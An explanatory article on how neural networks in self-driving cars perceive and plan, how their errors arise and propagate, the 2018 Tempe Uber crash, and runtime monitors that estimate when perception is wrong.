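# Safety of Self-Driving Cars That Rely on Neural Networks: Error Handling and Security

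## How does a self-driving car see and decide?

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake by itself. Some cars described this way need a driver who watches the road the whole time, while others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering vocabulary that much of the industry uses, lists "self-driving" as a deprecated term and defines more exact ones. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task, though perhaps only on certain roads or in certain weather. Driver assistance is the everyday name for a system that steers or controls speed while a human watches the road and remains responsible.

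Most people driven by an automated driving system are riding in a driverless taxi. In mid-November 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, ran such taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas, as the count depends on how the boundaries are drawn. The cars keep to ordinary streets for now, because California barred them from its freeways on 11 November after several had driven into construction zones, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in the other states too. Waymo has announced a launch in Germany, but Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes only mapping and tests with drivers at the wheel. Chinese companies have also run driverless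 taxis for several years.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Picture one of these cars on a city street at 50 km/h. Ahead is a crossing, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

Several kinds of sensor detect her at about the same moment. Cameras record colour and fine detail, such as a red light or the text on a sign. Lidar measures the distance and shape of objects by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does something similar with radio waves; it measures speed well and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents this mixture as indispensable, while other developers rely mainly on cameras. Waymo's cars also carry a detailed map, which already includes the crossing.

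Perception turns these measurements into a description of the objects, lanes, signs and free space on the road. The software matches lidar distances to pixels in the camera image to locate each object in three dimensions. A typical detector also scores each candidate object between 0 and 1, and the software keeps the candidates that score above some threshold. If this works correctly, the description includes, for example, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, moving left at walking pace.

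Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. She may keep walking, stop, or turn back, and the system assigns a probability to each. Planning then picks a path and speed that fit the likely futures, which here means staying in the lane and stopping before the crossing. Control converts that plan into brake pressure. The cycle runs many times a second.

Each step takes time, and at 50 km/h time is expensive. The car covers 13.9 metres every second. If the brakes take off 7 m/s of speed per second, which is hard braking on a dry road, the distance needed to stop is

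v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 14 m.

A half-second delay anywhere between the sensors and the brakes adds 13.9 m/s × 0.5 s ≈ 7 m to the stopping distance, for a total of about 21 m. If the pedestrian is 14 m away, a car that brakes at once stops just in front of her, but one that brakes half a second late hits her at roughly 35 km/h, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

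### What a neural network is

Neural networks do most of the work of perception and a growing share of the rest. A neural network is a mathematical function built from a great many small, identical steps. Each step takes some numbers x₁, x₂, … (at the start, the brightness of pixels, say), multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple curve:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

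The outputs of one layer of steps become the inputs of the next. The multipliers w and the offsets b are the network's weights. A large network has millions or billions of them, and together they determine what it does with any image.

A training program sets the network's weights, which start at random values. Engineers give it an example for which they have the right answer, such as a street photograph with a box hand-drawn around each pedestrian. A formula called the loss, L, measures how far the network's output is from that answer. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, then moves it slightly that way by replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Repeating this over millions of examples produces a network that detects pedestrians in photographs outside the training set. Engineers can train a planning network the same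 way, using a good driver's actual path as the right answer.

Earlier systems relied more on descriptions that programmers wrote. A programmer would decide, for example, that the record for a vehicle should include its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Such a list includes some facts that hardly matter and omits others that do. Driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer", Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the publication. In the newer approach, training also determines which features of an object to keep. For a pedestrian, these might include the position of her head, arms and legs, but the writer inferred this from a Waymo research paper and the company has not confirmed it.

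A neural network's mistakes are harder to trace than those of hand-written software. If a car running hand-written software ignores a pedestrian, an engineer can look for the responsible line of code. A trained network has no line that defines a pedestrian, only weights that gave good answers on the training examples. The same weights determine its output for a person dressed unlike anyone in those examples, and no one decided what that output should be.

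Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's largest "teacher" models are too big to run on a vehicle, so its cars use smaller "student" networks trained to reproduce the teachers' behaviour. Waymo refines the student networks further in simulation, with rewards and penalties for what the simulated car does.

### Separate modules or one trained whole

In the traditional, modular design, engineers build and test perception, prediction, planning and control separately. If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, they can check whether the list of detected objects included the pedestrian, and so find out which part went wrong.

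The weakness lies in the connections between modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that a compact list of objects discards much of what the sensors recorded. For example, the entry "pedestrian, 20 metres, walking left" omits that the pedestrian is looking at her phone. Mistakes in one module also affect the modules after it, a problem that *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) describes as the accumulation of errors across modules.

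End-to-end designs address this by training a single network to map sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and braking. The idea predates modern deep learning. Guan and colleagues trace it to ALVINN, an early network that turned images of the road into steering commands, and to PilotNet, which learned from recordings of human drivers and steered a real car. But copying human drivers has limits. The same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on where the car is going, so later networks also took a route command as input. When the car drifts slightly from what a human would have done, its cameras record views that are rare in the training data, so the network's next output is a little worse, and the mistakes compound.

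The term "end-to-end" now covers more than networks that turn pixels directly into steering commands. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, uses it to describe how a system is trained, not how it is structured. In his view, the system can have several parts as long as the error signal from the final driving decision flows back through all of them. Waymo's system has three parts. One quickly combines the sensor data and produces a list of objects, a second interprets the scene as a whole, and a decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path. Some other end-to-end networks produce no list of objects. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls these action-only models and distinguishes them from networks that engineers also train on perception.

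For safety, that difference probably matters more than the label. If a system produces an object list, a person or another program can compare it with the road. Waymo gives this as a reason for keeping distinct parts, and it adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path before the car follows it. Tesla and the British company Wayve rely on larger, simpler networks. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, concedes that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but says that writing human values into code proved very difficult. According to Understanding AI, both camps probably exaggerate their differences, and Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Outsiders will find it hard to settle the matter because almost all public information about these designs comes from the companies that sell them.

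Two newer components appear in both kinds of design. One is the vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together so it can connect a scene with general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, and the model can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo says these models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging positions, so it runs one alongside a faster network. Some researchers have such a model produce the driving action itself. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* presents language as a way to inspect a network's reasoning that purely visual end-to-end systems lack. It is less clear whether language improves the driving or only the explanations, and Guan and colleagues list the link between words and actions among the field's open problems.

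A world model predicts how a scene will develop. At the crossing, a planner could use one to compare what would happen if the car braked or kept going. World models also help in training. *LWDrive* (2026) notes that predicting the future of a scene gives a network much more to learn from than a single recorded path. Waymo (2026) uses a world model to generate artificial camera and lidar data for simulated driving, including scenes where a car comes the wrong way down the road.

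### Who has to notice the mistake

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the human and the system divide the work.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when something fails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one function each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
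| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | All roads a human could manage |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to car owners is in this category, despite its name. Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must respond to the system's requests for help. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after a request. Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams until January 2026. Waymo's taxis are Level 4.

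Engineers call the "conditions" in the last column the operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and so on that they designed the system for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A regulator can narrow the permitted conditions further, as California has done with freeways.

A level records which jobs the designer has given to the driver and which to the system, not how well the system does them, so a Level 4 system may still do its job badly. Level 2 and Level 4 differ in who must catch the system's mistakes. If a driver-assistance system misses the pedestrian at the crossing, the driver is supposed to see her and brake. SAE International makes the driver responsible for checking the system's performance at Levels 1 and 2, and the system responsible from Level 3 upwards. At Level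 4 the system must also reach a minimal risk condition on its own when it cannot safely continue. This is a stable, stopped state, ideally out of traffic, such as on the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing.

Remote staff cannot be relied on to catch a pedestrian the network has missed. Under SAE's definition, a remote assistant gives advice when the car requests it, such as confirming that an object in the lane is an empty bag, while the system continues to do all the driving. A network that misses a pedestrian does not usually signal the error, so the car usually won't request help. Another part of the car has to detect the error.

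### From a fault to an injury

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues gave standard meanings to three words for such mistakes that everyday speech uses interchangeably. A fault is the cause of a problem, such as a defect in a part. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the system's service becomes wrong.

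Suppose the pedestrian is wearing a long, dark rain cape, and the training images contained very few people dressed like that. The perception network gives her a score of 0.6, where other pedestrians get 0.95. The threshold is 0.5, so on most days the car detects her. This weakness is an insufficiency, because the network works as its engineers built it but is barely good enough for the situation. One evening the heater that keeps the camera window clear stops working, which is a fault. The image blurs, her score falls to 0.4, and the list of objects no longer includes her, which is an error. The automated driving system fails when its planner proposes a path straight over the crossing at full speed. The car is now heading for a person at 50 km/h, which is a hazard because it can lead to injury. If the car hits her, the result is harm, which the international car-safety standard ISO 26262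 defines, as quoted in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons".

The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any step. A fault may lie dormant, as when a broken heater causes no error on a dry afternoon. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become failures. For example, the car still brakes if the lidar detects a solid object on the crossing and the planner uses that information.

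In this story, a weak network and a broken heater together produced the hazard, but either could have produced it alone, and so could a third cause.

A hazard can arise because a part breaks. If a camera fails completely, even a pedestrian in ordinary clothes might be missing from its image. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers only hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction.

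A part can also work as built and still not be good enough. If the cape had been slightly darker, the score would have dropped below 0.5 even with a clean window. No component would have malfunctioned, so the hazard would fall outside ISO's definition. Avižienis and colleagues include such cases, because they also count a service as failed when it meets a specification that describes the task inadequately. No one has written a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and neural networks have to rely on training examples instead, so this broader definition fits them rather well.

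Finally, someone can cause the hazard on purpose, for example by giving the camera a misleading pattern to record or by changing the weights stored in the car's computer. Avižienis and colleagues classify such an act as a malicious fault. They add that an outside fault can only do damage if the system already contains a weakness, which they call a vulnerability, that lets it in.

The three origins have separate industry standards and differ greatly in practice. Heaters and cameras wear out one at a time, at rates engineers can estimate, and a second sensor can often make up for the loss. An insufficiency is present in every car that runs the same software, so a cape that defeats one car on a dim evening would defeat the others in the same conditions. An attacker can choose the crossing, the hour and the weak spot instead of relying on chance.

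## How do its neural networks go wrong without an attacker?

A perception network can miss a pedestrian even when every sensor works, its weights are intact and nobody has tampered with the scene. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) sorts the insufficiencies behind such errors into five kinds: weaknesses in generalization, robustness, plausibility, efficiency and explainability. An insufficiency stays hidden until particular data triggers it, as the dark rain cape did at the crossing.

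### Five kinds of insufficiency

Generalization is a network's ability to handle things unlike its training examples. Training puts no firm limit on the network's output for such things. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) give the example of electric scooters in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. Many training sets contained no scooters, so a network would generally label the riders as pedestrians. A scooter at 20 km/h covers 11 metres in two seconds, while a walking pedestrian covers less than three. A car that predicts walking speed for the rider may therefore pull out into the scooter's path. Engineers can add scooters to the training set, but there will always be other rare objects. The usual training methods also count every example equally, however serious the consequences of an error.

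A robust network still recognizes ordinary objects when the image is damaged. Dust, raindrops or a squashed insect on the lens, or data lost on the way from the sensor, can change the numbers that enter the network. Each layer adds up thousands of numbers, so many small changes can combine into a large one. The network may then miss a pedestrian it would have detected through a clean lens, so the car brakes late or not at all. Attackers can exploit the same sensitivity.

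A network's output can also be physically impossible. Training rewards patterns that match the labels, but it doesn't require that people stand on the ground or have a human size. Sämann and colleagues mention pedestrians detected in positions that violate the laws of physics. The typical hazard is a phantom obstacle that makes the car brake hard on a fast road with traffic close behind. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates this hazard as fairly controllable because a driver might regain control. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so the rating looks too mild for Level 4.

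Efficiency matters because a large network needs more computing power than a car can easily carry. Engineers can shrink the network, which usually makes it less accurate or less robust, or they can accept slower output. *ADPerf* (2025) traces a case in which an overloaded system dropped so many frames that its software deleted an obstacle from memory. When the system detected the obstacle again, it had no history for it and predicted its path badly, and the car froze while it repeatedly replanned. In other situations, the delay makes the car brake too late.

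Poor explainability can contribute to crashes indirectly. It lets the other weaknesses go undetected in testing, because engineers cannot tell from a network's weights what it relies on. For example, a network that recognises pedestrians only by their legs could pass its tests and then miss a person whose legs are behind a parked car.

Sämann and colleagues attribute all five partly to choices engineers can improve, such as the training data, and partly to how current networks work, which they take as given.

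### Wrong and confident

These errors would be easier to handle if a network always reported low confidence when it was wrong. Often it doesn't, and the reason lies partly in the formula that produces the confidence. A network that sorts objects into classes first computes a raw score z for each class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

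Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, and the camera records a scooter rider. The network produces the scores 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the confidence in "pedestrian" is 403.4 / 413.5, or 98%.

Softmax divides all the confidence among the available classes, which do not include "none of these." It also depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the top class 98% confidence, and so do scores of 1, −3 and −4, although the second set reflects much weaker evidence for every class.

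Training tends to make the problem worse. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the confidence in the right answer. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even after the answer is correct. Sämann and colleagues report that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and they recommend a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one fixed number. Dividing by 2 in this example lowers the confidence to 82%, but the label is still wrong, and a real pedestrian with the same scores would also get 82%.

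### Which errors matter

Most errors do not cause a crash. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a network that sees an unfamiliar sign ordering drivers to stop and confuses it with another sign that has the same meaning, so the car still stops.

Whether a missed detection leads to a collision often depends on how far away the person or object is and how long the network misses it. The car in the crossing example travels at 50 km/h and needs 14 metres to stop. At an assumed ten frames a second, it moves 1.4 metres between frames. If the network misses a pedestrian 100 metres away in a single frame, the car still has ample room to stop. If she is 20 metres away, the car has only 6 metres to spare, so it can still stop after four missed frames in a row but not after five.

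*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard measures of detector performance, such as mean average precision, treat all errors equally. It proposes weighting each error by the braking it would require, with separate measures for phantom objects and missed ones.

Perception error models go a step further and test what the rest of the system does with the errors. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, write the list of perceived objects as W + E, where W is the real set of objects and E is the error. The car's response is then

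R = DP(W + E),

where DP, the driving policy, is the software that decides how to drive. In a simulator W is known exactly. Researchers can add a chosen error, such as a missing car or a shifted position, and watch whether the simulated vehicle crashes. They don't need to simulate raindrops or laser pulses. The same error may be harmless to one driving policy and dangerous to another, which is why *PEM* (2023) argues that no score for perception alone can settle whether it is good enough.

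### Errors that last or coincide

A tracker is a program between detection and planning that links detections of the same object across successive frames. It estimates the object's speed and keeps track of it through brief gaps in detection, so a single missed frame usually does no harm. After a longer gap, it deletes the object. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

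A controller can still brake late after a missing object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) made the vehicle ahead disappear from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The study attributed these gaps to an attacker, but a controller that receives an incomplete list of objects would respond the same way to an accidental gap.

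Piazzoni and colleagues tested how collisions depend on how often a car is detected and how long each gap in detection lasts. They connected Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, to a simulator and replaced its perception with an error model. The simulated car followed another vehicle towards a red light, while the model randomly removed that vehicle from the list of detected objects for varying lengths of time. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames with a detection rose, but only up to about 75%. The length of the longest gap mattered much more. Over eight seconds at ten frames a second, 75% detection could mean twenty scattered misses or two whole seconds with no car in the list, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

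In their other tests, however, moderate errors in a pedestrian's position hardly affected safety. When a pedestrian stood in the road, the simulated car failed even with perfect perception, so the driving policy was at fault.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a wider range of errors at an intersection without traffic lights. The car had to cross a stream of five vehicles that had right of way and travelled at up to 54 km/h. Of 18,356 simulations, 9,661 included an injected error. Missed vehicles, blind regions, rotated positions, delays and phantom vehicles (sometimes regarded as mainly a nuisance) all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Stretching or shrinking every vehicle's distance by the same proportion reduced the safety margin but did not significantly raise those odds. The experiment covered only one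 intersection and one control program.

Errors in different parts of a system are most dangerous when they coincide. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 100. If their misses are unrelated, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in fog so thick that the lidar fails too, both will miss the pedestrian at least once in 1,000 cases.

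Planning can also fail in the same situation as perception. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) examined such combinations and found that the driving policy's own failure rate had the largest effect on safety. For example, if perception misses one hazard in 1,000 and half of those misses lead to accidents, the result is 5 accidents per 10,000 hazards. A driving policy that mishandles one correctly detected hazard in 200 adds about 50. This finding depends on perception failures being rare, and bad weather or an unfamiliar city can make them more common.

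### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator sat at the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

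The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in 28 metres, so the system could have started braking roughly four seconds after detection and still stopped in time.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; outside the car's path |
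| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Moving along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed |
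| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |

The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking across the road. It predicted that she would stay still or, when a label lasted a little longer, that she would travel along her lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's software did not give pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing. If the label "pedestrian" had persisted, however, the software could have predicted a crossing from her movement.

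The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to respond, without alerting her. The software also limited braking to 7 m/s², although the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road, and allowed braking to increase by only 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, reaching 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. Uber had also designed the system to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely, not if it would only reduce the severity.

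The car struck her at 63 km/h. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, it would have struck her at about 30 km/h if it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the system recognised the emergency.

The operator had a television show streaming on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars some months earlier and rarely checked the recordings of the remaining operators. It had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed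 ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, inadequate oversight of operators and inadequate safeguards against inattention. It listed two other contributing factors: the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

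The network's changing labels were a perception error, and steady recognition of a pedestrian might have prevented the crash. But Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced the critical step in simulation without any wrong labels. Perception detected a crossing pedestrian correctly in every frame but sometimes lost her tracking history. As the chance of losing it approached one half, the car could no longer estimate her speed and did not brake. This suggests that the rule for discarding history was enough to turn a wrong label into a failure.

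Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That software both classified the woman correctly and kept her tracking history, so the test doesn't show how much each change helped. Still, system design seems more responsible. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, so it could have expected its perception software to struggle with them.

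### End-to-end planners in rare traffic

The Tempe rule sat between perception and prediction, so training the whole system together might remove such problems. Testing this requires a closed loop, in which the planner's outputs move the car and so change what its sensors record next. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) built one in *Driving in Corner Case* for UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end research planners from 2023.

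The tests used more than 500 segments of real traffic from a Waymo dataset. In the first run of each segment, the planner drove while the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. A prediction model trained on real traffic then proposed 32 possible paths for one nearby vehicle. The platform chose a plausible, smooth path that would have led to an early collision with the planner's car on the route it had just driven, and ran the segment again with the vehicle on that path. The reruns included cut-ins, sudden braking by the car in front and conflicts at intersections. An image generator turned each scene into realistic camera pictures, with no patterns added to mislead the network.

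The planner UniAD completed 86.7% of segments in the recorded traffic and 39.8% in the difficult traffic. Another planner, VAD, fell from 80.6% to 40.8%. UniAD kept to the drivable area about equally well in both, scoring 0.976 and 0.978, but its score for avoiding collisions dropped from 0.892 to 0.550.

These figures do not measure how often the planners would crash in ordinary driving, because the platform selected paths that led to collisions. Geng and colleagues do not report how human drivers performed on the same segments, so it is unclear how many of the crashes were avoidable. The planners also updated their paths only twice a second, a severe handicap when the car in front brakes suddenly.

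Another problem is that UniAD detected objects much less accurately in the generated images, with a mean average precision of 18.5, compared with 37.9 on real ones. Both kinds of traffic used generated images, so image quality alone cannot explain the fall in completed segments, but weak detection may do more harm in a cut-in than on an open road. The study gives good evidence that these planners performed badly when other drivers behaved unusually, but less evidence about why.

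### Finding the error

Because Uber's system was modular, its records from the Tempe crash contain the label, the predicted path and the planned action at each moment. The NTSB could therefore trace the error from the changing labels to the lost history to the suppressed braking, and Uber's engineers could then rewrite the rule that discarded the history.

For an end-to-end network that produces only a path, the equivalent record would contain the sensor data and a path leading into the pedestrian. Investigators could rerun the network on altered images, such as ones with the bicycle removed, to see whether the path changes. This might show what the network is sensitive to, but engineers would still have to retrain it, which can change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well.

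An end-to-end design that also outputs a list of detected objects falls in between. Even if the pedestrian is on the list, the error could still lie in perception, because the planning part may use internal signals that the list does not show. In one test scene from Geng and colleagues, UniAD's planned path began to swerve away from the other vehicle, but the car still crashed. VAD's path showed no evasive move. The difference suggests that UniAD had detected the danger in some form. The path alone does not show whether VAD missed the vehicle or wrongly predicted where it was going.

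## How can the car detect that a network is wrong?

Engineers test a perception network by comparing its output with boxes that people drew around every pedestrian. A car on the road has no such boxes, and if another component already had the correct list of objects, the car would use that list instead of the network's output. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman point out in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that a car in traffic can therefore only estimate how well its perception is working.

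A runtime monitor estimates whether the network is wrong by using a substitute for the right answer, such as the network's uncertainty, the unfamiliarity of the image, the activity inside the network, the laws of physics, or the output of another sensor or network. The monitor turns this substitute into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Researchers judge a monitor by its detection rate, the share of real errors that set off an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that do. A more sensitive threshold raises both. AUROC, a common summary measure, covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

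### Uncertainty

A network's own confidence is a poor guide, since softmax can give 98% to a wrong label. A better one comes from an ensemble, a group of networks that engineers train separately from different random starting weights. Where the training examples settle the answer, the networks tend to agree. Where the examples leave it open, the outputs depend more on the starting weights and spread out. The standard deviation measures that spread:

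σ = √(((p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²) / M),

where M is the number of networks, p₁ to p_M are their confidences and p̄ is the average. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses this number as a rough stand-in for the networks' unknown uncertainty about stop signs.

Suppose four networks give a clearly visible pedestrian scores of 0.96, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92. The average is 0.94 and σ is about 0.02. For the pedestrian in the dark rain cape, they give scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. The average is 0.55, still above the detection threshold of 0.5, but σ is about 0.27. A monitor that raises an alarm when σ exceeds 0.15 would do so only for her.

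The networks can also disagree about where an object is. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, compute one score for position and another for existence:

u_position = 1 − (average overlap between pairs of boxes),

u_existence = 1 − (s₁ + … + s_M) / M.

The overlap of two boxes is their shared volume divided by their combined volume. Each network's confidence is s, or zero if the network draws no box. If three of four networks draw a box with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the existence score is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4. If the three pairs of boxes overlap by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the position score is 0.3.

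Four networks need about four times the computing power of one. Monte Carlo dropout needs less computation. It uses a single network, switches off a random part of it on each run and measures how much the output varies, but it still takes several runs per image. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) reports results comparable to dropout from a more efficient design, and a hybrid of the two beat full ensembles on certain measures with much less computation. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) instead varies the colours of each candidate object. In its example, lowering the detection threshold to 0.05 recovers missed objects but adds phantom ones, which the colour test then filters out. In the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues conclude that the available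 approximations are either too slow for a car or not reliable enough for safety-critical use, though they expect this could change quickly.

Uncertainty scores work best for ambiguous objects, such as a blurred or half-hidden pedestrian. They miss errors that all the networks share. If none of the networks has a class for scooters, they may all label a scooter rider a pedestrian with high confidence. And if no network draws a box around an object, the car can't compute an uncertainty score for it.

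Thresholds can also fail when conditions change. Patel and Jung trained ensembles of lidar detectors on two public collections of recorded drives, KITTI and nuScenes. They chose thresholds that kept the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a limit, then used the same thresholds under other conditions. When they counted every frame as separate evidence, some thresholds chosen for nearby cars accepted too many wrong detections at long range, and some chosen in clear weather did so in rain. AUROC, the usual measure, did not fall in the rain and so did not reveal the problem. The thresholds that stayed within the limit under the new conditions rejected most of the correct detections, so the planner would not have received those real cars.

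Consecutive frames resemble each other, so it is more accurate to count each recording as a single piece of evidence. By that count, neither collection had enough recordings to show whether any of the limits held. To show with 95% confidence that a 1% limit holds in rain, a developer would need about 300 independent rain recordings, even if the monitor accepted no wrong detections in any of them, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

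### Unfamiliar input

Another approach looks at the image before the network processes it. Simple programs can check the brightness and noise, or look for water drops on the lens. A more elaborate monitor uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds images well if they resemble its training examples and badly if they don't, so the average squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x̂ serves as the score:

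e = ((x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²) / n.

Such tests are good at detecting a fogged camera window, heavy rain or a failing sensor. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the simple programs do not reliably detect subtle changes, such as a new type of object in an otherwise normal street. An autoencoder is more likely to detect them, but it may learn different features from those the perception network relies on.

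A network can also handle unfamiliar input correctly and make mistakes on familiar input. For example, it may detect every car in its first snowfall and then miss a pedestrian on an ordinary sunny street. Ferreira and colleagues report that most detectors of unfamiliar input produce many false alarms and miss many errors when researchers test how well they identify the network's actual mistakes.

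Some tests examine each detected object instead of the whole image. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that the standard way of evaluating these tests hides their main weakness because it scores only the boxes that the detector has drawn. In one set of pictures of unfamiliar objects, a detector trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images, so those images did not affect the score.

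Montoya and colleagues recounted using the labelled positions of the unknown objects. The methods identified about 14% of the objects that resembled a known class, such as a fox for a network trained on dogs, and between 3% and 9% of the objects least like the training classes. Most of the rest went undetected, and the objects that resembled a known class were also the most likely to receive its label. The pictures were general photographs, so the rates on real roads may differ, and a lower detection threshold would find more objects but also produce more false detections. Still, a test that depends on the detector's boxes cannot help with a pedestrian the detector has missed.

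### Activity inside the network

A network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between receiving an image and producing the final list of objects. These might contain signs of difficulty that are lost in the output. One kind of monitor records which activations are above zero and compares the pattern with patterns stored during training. Another is a small network that learns from past mistakes which activations tend to precede an error. Ferreira and colleagues find the results inconsistent because the best layer to monitor changes from one dataset to the next.

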